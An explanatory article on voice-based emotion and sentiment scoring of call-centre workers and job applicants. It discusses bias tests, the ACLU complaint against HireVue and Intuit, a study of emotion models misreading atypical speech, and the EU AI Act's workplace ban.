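A probe can show that the embedding still contains gender, but not that the emotion score depends on it. To test that, the developer has to change the voice and see whether the score changes. A model could pass this test even if gender is still easy to detect in its embedding. That may be better than removing gender if the model uses it only to judge whether a pitch is high or low for the speaker.

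The repaired model also needs testing on a collection not used in the repair, preferably one with the confound reversed. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examines gender fairness across collections. In the version of the 1,000 clips with the gender imbalance reversed, "below 200 Hz" is right 90% of the time. The change from 60% to 90% shows that this rule still depends on the mix of women and men. Pitch measured against each speaker's own average would score 100% on all three versions if every speaker had clips with both ratings.

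## Voice scoring of workers and job applicants

Developers can run these checks on their own models, but the people being scored usually can't. A call-centre worker or job applicant rarely sees the software, its training data or even its criteria.

### Constant recording in call centres

In November 2025, researchers surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres. Their article in Social Europe reports that 81.3% of respondents in telecoms and finance had their voices constantly recorded. This typically included sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative a conversation is. The researchers give no separate figure for sentiment analysis, so the share of workers it covers may be lower.

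They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that sentiment-related metrics could affect up to 40% of variable pay, the part that depends on performance. If variable pay makes up a tenth of a worker's earnings, the metrics could affect up to 4% of those earnings. The article has no information on how common the 40% maximum is.

Some workers' scores dropped without explanation after the software was introduced. Many of the representatives suspected that accents affected the scores and that the software might disadvantage neurodivergent staff, and they worried that it also scored tone. Suppliers and managers typically answered that it analysed only the technical content of a call. The researchers tested neither claim. Scores could also have dropped for other reasons, such as the software using different criteria from those supervisors had used.

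The suspicion about accents is plausible, because audio-language models have given the same script different scores in different accents. Some employers also don't hide that they measure tone. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* summarises a magazine feature reporting that the insurer MetLife monitors its call-centre agents' pitch and tone of voice. This doesn't show how pitch affects an agent's score, or that the British call centres use similar software.

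An accent can lower a score even if the software scores only content, as suppliers say, because it usually gets the words from a speech recogniser, which can make more errors with some accents. An employer could check this by having people correct the transcripts of a sample of calls and scoring them again. If scores rise more for agents with some accents than for others, transcription errors were lowering their scores. To check whether tone affects scores, the employer could have agents repeat the same lines in a different tone. If a score is based only on content, it should change only when the transcript changes.

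Supervisors used to judge agents on a sample of calls, whereas software can score every call. Averaging over more calls reduces only random errors, so the scores become more consistent but not necessarily more objective, though employers present them as both. Suppose a program's errors vary by about one point from call to call, and it also takes 0.2 points off everyone with a particular accent. The random error in an average of five calls is about 0.45 points, more than twice the penalty. Over 400 calls it falls to 0.05 points, so the penalty could easily determine who gets a bonus.

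### The complaint against HireVue and Intuit

On 19 March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups accused Intuit, which makes tax software, and HireVue, which supplies video interviews, of discriminating against a deaf employee. They filed with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Everything in the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) is an allegation.

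The employee, D.K., is a Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit each tax season since late 2019, earned bonuses every year and supported a team of about 400 people. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to record answers to about a dozen questions on HireVue's platform. She requested captions typed by a person, and Intuit told her the platform had subtitles. She found no option to turn them on, so she relied on less accurate automatic captions from her browser.

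Intuit rejected her in August. An email in September advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

The ACLU describes how the software could have marked her down without measuring her tone. A speech recogniser transcribes an applicant's answers, a second system interprets the text, and a third scores it against a list of competencies. An error in the transcript would carry through to the score.

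According to HR Dive, HireVue's chief executive called the complaint "entirely without merit" and said Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Fisher Phillips' *AI screening systems face fresh scrutiny* reports that Intuit also denied the allegations and said it accommodates all applicants. It is unclear what the agencies have since decided.

If HireVue's account is right, a transcription error can't explain the rejection, although the dispute over captions would remain. The complaint offers no direct evidence against that account, stating only that AI "can be used" to transcribe answers without alleging that Intuit used it for D.K.'s interview. D.K. inferred from the return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had written the feedback, but the wording could equally have come from a template.

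An earlier episode in the complaint is more informative because its explanation doesn't depend on guessing what a hidden model does. In D.K.'s first year, Intuit's own software measured how closely she followed scripts on customer calls and reported that she was deviating from them. After a meeting with her manager, she learned that the software was failing to recognise some of her words because of her accent. Her supervisors said they couldn't fix the measure, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. This is still one side's account, and it concerns different software from HireVue's.

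The ACLU cites a study in which speech recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. At that rate, an agent who read a script perfectly would appear to have said only about half of it. Checking a script is much more sensitive to such errors than scoring empathy over a whole session, as *Rate My Therapist* did, because every wrongly transcribed word counts against the speaker.

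### Neutral speech that models label as sad

Software that does judge the voice can also fail on atypical speech. In *Affect Models Have Weak Generalizability to Atypical Speech*, Narain, Romana and colleagues (2025) ran four emotion models on 11,184 recordings of 434 people. Most of the speakers had Parkinson's disease (284), cerebral palsy (78) or ALS (53), which progressively weakens the muscles. Speech-language pathologists had rated each recording from 1 to 7 for how hard it was to understand, how harsh it sounded and how monotonous its pitch was.

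Some recordings were voice commands and others were sentences read aloud. Nearly all of these were emotionally neutral, so "neutral" was almost always the right answer. Narain and colleagues compared them with similar recordings of typical speech. The table gives the percentage of recordings that two of the models labelled neutral or sad. The two models are Odyssey, a WavLM network trained on podcast clips, and the audio version of GPT-4o.

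| Recordings | Odyssey: neutral | Odyssey: sad | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: sad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands, typical speech | 90 | 4 | 88 | 1 |
| Commands, atypical, less monotonous | 36 | 48 | 82 | 5 |
| Commands, atypical, more monotonous | 11 | 76 | 60 | 21 |
| Sentences, typical speech | 90 | 4 | 91 | 1 |
| Sentences, atypical, less monotonous | 10 | 72 | 52 | 4 |
| Sentences, atypical, more monotonous | 2 | 86 | 47 | 13 |

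Odyssey scores typical and atypical speech very differently, but the recordings come from different collections. The atypical clips were about twice as long, and the microphones and speakers' ages probably differed too. Comparing more and less monotonous speakers within the atypical collection avoids much of this problem. Odyssey labeled 48% of commands from the less monotonous speakers "sad", compared with 76% from the more monotonous ones.

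That rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Narain and colleagues' confidence intervals treat each clip as independent, although there were about 26 clips per speaker. Even if each speaker counted only once, and the speakers were split between the two groups in the same proportion as the clips, the rise would be about six standard errors. GPT-4o's smaller rise, from 5% to 21%, would be about four.

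A flat voice can be a sign of sadness in someone whose pitch normally varies. But Parkinson's can flatten a person's pitch whatever their mood, so a model that treats flatness as sadness will be wrong about many people with the disease. The study doesn't prove that flat pitch caused the errors, because a speaker with a monotonous voice may also sound harsh or be hard to understand, and ratings of both were associated with similar increases. Flattening the pitch of typical speakers' neutral sentences would test the effect of pitch separately.

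In unscripted speech, SpeechBrain, which was trained on acted recordings, labelled 58% of the less intelligible clips as happy, compared with 29% of the more intelligible ones. Odyssey labelled the less intelligible clips as sad more often (73% against 56%). If these speakers had really been happier or sadder, the two models should have agreed on which. The disagreement suggests that at least one model mistook a speech condition for an emotion, and that the mistake depends on the model's training data.

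GPT-4o may have done better partly because it uses the words. A model that gives little weight to the voice is less likely to misclassify a flat voice as sad.

Narain and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling GPT-4o in the prompt that a speaker's voice was harsher, flatter or less intelligible than usual raised the share of neutral labels by only two or three points. Retraining a version of Odyssey that scores valence worked better. The training data was atypical speech, labelled with GPT-4o's ratings of the transcripts. For less intelligible speech, the correlation between the model's scores and those ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.31, and performance on typical speech didn't suffer. But GPT-4o supplied both the training and test labels, so the retrained model may partly have learned to copy its ratings. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether the model got better at recognising how the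 speakers felt.

These were research models, not products employers use to score staff, but a vendor whose product is built on a similar network has reason to check for the same fault. Narain and colleagues cite an estimate that a voice, speech or language condition affects about 10% of American adults each year, so a large call centre probably employs some people with one.

### What a vendor's 92% means

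Valence AI, a San Francisco company, sells software that classifies a caller's emotional state during live calls. It also offers tools to coach agents during calls and review the calls afterwards. According to Biometric Update's *The rise of emotion as a trust signal*, Valence says the software normalises pitch and timbre to separate emotion from demographic characteristics. The company also says it trained its models on a diverse range of speakers and that they were 92% accurate on internal benchmarks.

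Biometric Update cites no outside test of these claims. Valence has two US patents on its method, but a patent doesn't certify its accuracy.

Valence's 92% figure means little without the details of the test. An uneven mix of emotions, or speakers who also appeared in the training data, could have inflated it, as both can in research models. There is no evidence that the test had either flaw, but the figure alone can't rule them out.

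Biometric Update also mentions a 2024 study of spontaneous voice messages, in which the best model reached 42.58%. It rightly warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the emotions, recordings and measures of accuracy may all differ. The lower figure is a reason to ask for results on real calls, but it doesn't show that Valence's software would score 42%.

How well pitch normalisation works depends on what the software compares the speaker with. Suppose one agent's pitch usually ranges from 100 to 140 Hz and another's, because of a speech condition, from 116 to 124 Hz. Subtracting each agent's average of 120 Hz leaves the second voice just as flat as before. Also dividing by each agent's usual spread would put the two voices on the same scale, but the software would need earlier recordings of each speaker in a range of moods, which it won't have for a first-time caller.

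Researchers could test the Amazon Halo by buying one and playing recordings to it. Call-centre software is harder for outsiders to get, but an employer that already pays for it could run a similar test. The employer could record staff with different accents and voices reading the same scripted calls, submit the recordings, then shift the pitch of each one and submit it again. Workers would learn much more from published results for each group than from an overall accuracy figure.

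### What the European Union bans

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

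The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, typing rhythm and the voice. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, and the Commission takes this limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules for such systems. On this reading, sentiment analysis of written text is allowed.

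| Use | Commission's view |
| --- | --- |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice | Not covered by this ban |
| An employee uses voice feedback only for training, with no effect on the job | Allowed if personnel managers don't see the results |
| An employer infers applicants' emotions during recruitment | Banned |
| A school infers students' interest and attention | Banned |
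| Software infers the tone of a written article | Not covered by this ban |

The exceptions are narrow. The Commission accepts systems that help an autistic employee, for example, but therapeutic uses require a certified medical device. Software that monitors staff for burnout or depression remains banned. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer might measure the anxiety of someone operating dangerous machinery, but couldn't then use the data to assess that person's work.

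A transcript of a call falls between the Commission's examples, because the software processes a voice to produce the text but infers the sentiment from the words. By the Commission's reasoning, a system that scores only the transcript is probably allowed, although its one example of text analysis concerns an article. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) uses sentiment analysis of sales calls as a case study and predicts difficulties in practice. British suppliers assure workers that the software analyses only content, and whether the same product is legal in the EU could therefore depend on that assurance. A supplier would have trouble giving it for an audio-language model that takes in words and voice together.

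The Commission doesn't count detecting a raised voice or a whisper as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Software could apparently show an agent the message "your pitch rose by 15%" but not "you sounded angry". A product that graded staff on average pitch and never mentioned emotion might therefore escape the ban, even though it could be more unfair than one that tried to measure anger properly. Calling the result a "warmth" or "empathy" score probably wouldn't help the vendor, because the Commission interprets emotion broadly and says companies can't avoid the ban by referring to attitudes instead.

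Monitoring customers could also affect staff. The Commission's example is software that helps employees cope with angry callers, but an employer could use the same readings to grade the agent who took the call. An agent who happened to serve more customers with flat or harsh voices might then get lower scores. The guidelines don't discuss this use.

D.K.'s script measure would also fall outside the ban, because it compared words with a script and did not infer emotion. Other parts of the Act treat AI used to manage workers as high-risk and require human oversight. That requirement has been delayed until 2 December 2027.

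### Banning the scores or testing them

The Act's recitals justify the ban by citing the limited reliability of emotion recognition, the variation in expression between cultures and within one person, and the power imbalance that leaves workers and students vulnerable. Neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further in the Atlantic feature, as quoted by The Decoder, saying that tones of voice have no inherent emotional meaning, only a relational one. A ban can be justified without a claim that strong. Listeners recognise emotions from speech better than chance, but a cue that is right on average can still be wrong about a particular employee, who can't easily refuse to be recorded.

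Britain has no equivalent ban, but unions there have asked for one in hiring. Hogg (2024), in *British unions want new law to stop firms from using AI*, reported that the country's biggest trade union group had warned that the UK was losing a "race against time" to regulate the technology before firms used tone of voice and facial recognition to make biased hires.

Some objections would remain even if the software were accurate. Ellen Cushing, who wrote the Atlantic feature, worries that workers would also have to seem cheerful enough for the software.

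The best argument for allowing the scores is that a supervisor who listens to five calls also judges tone, and may share the prejudices that a model learns from its labellers. Testers can have software score thousands of recordings that differ only in pitch or accent, and so detect a bias that nobody could measure in one supervisor. This helps only if someone runs the test and acts on the result, and no vendor discussed here has published such a test.

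Letting workers challenge their scores would help with some errors. The British researchers found that feelings about the software were less negative where managers could correct its mistakes. This is evidence of how fair the process seemed to the people in it, but it doesn't show whether the corrected scores were right. Many managers also had a limited understanding of how the scores worked.

Appeals work best for obvious errors, such as a polite call that the software marks as hostile. They are unlikely to expose a penalty of 0.2 points on every call, because no single score looks wrong. Finding that takes a comparison across many workers, which an individual can't make but an auditor or a workplace committee could. Workers also have to know that the software exists. On the CWU's *T&FS* page about AI, the Communication Workers Union reports that 79.3% of its telecoms and finance members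 in a 2024 survey were unaware of new technology at work and their ability to challenge it. (The figure combines two questions, so it doesn't show how many knew about the software but not how to object.)

The case for prohibition is currently stronger than the case for regulated use when scores infer a worker's emotions from the voice and affect pay or hiring. Supporters of regulated use assume a validated product, but the public evidence doesn't yet show that one exists. The Commission's exception for training keeps some of the possible benefit, since an agent can still get feedback on a call without risking a bonus.

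The case for a ban is weaker for software that scores transcripts. A ban would also rule out simple checks, such as whether an agent read out a legal warning, and correcting the transcript shows directly whether the software got the words wrong. According to D.K.'s complaint, Intuit responded to the fault she described by taking her off the phones. Testing error rates by accent and disability, together with a right to have a person listen to the call, would address that fault.
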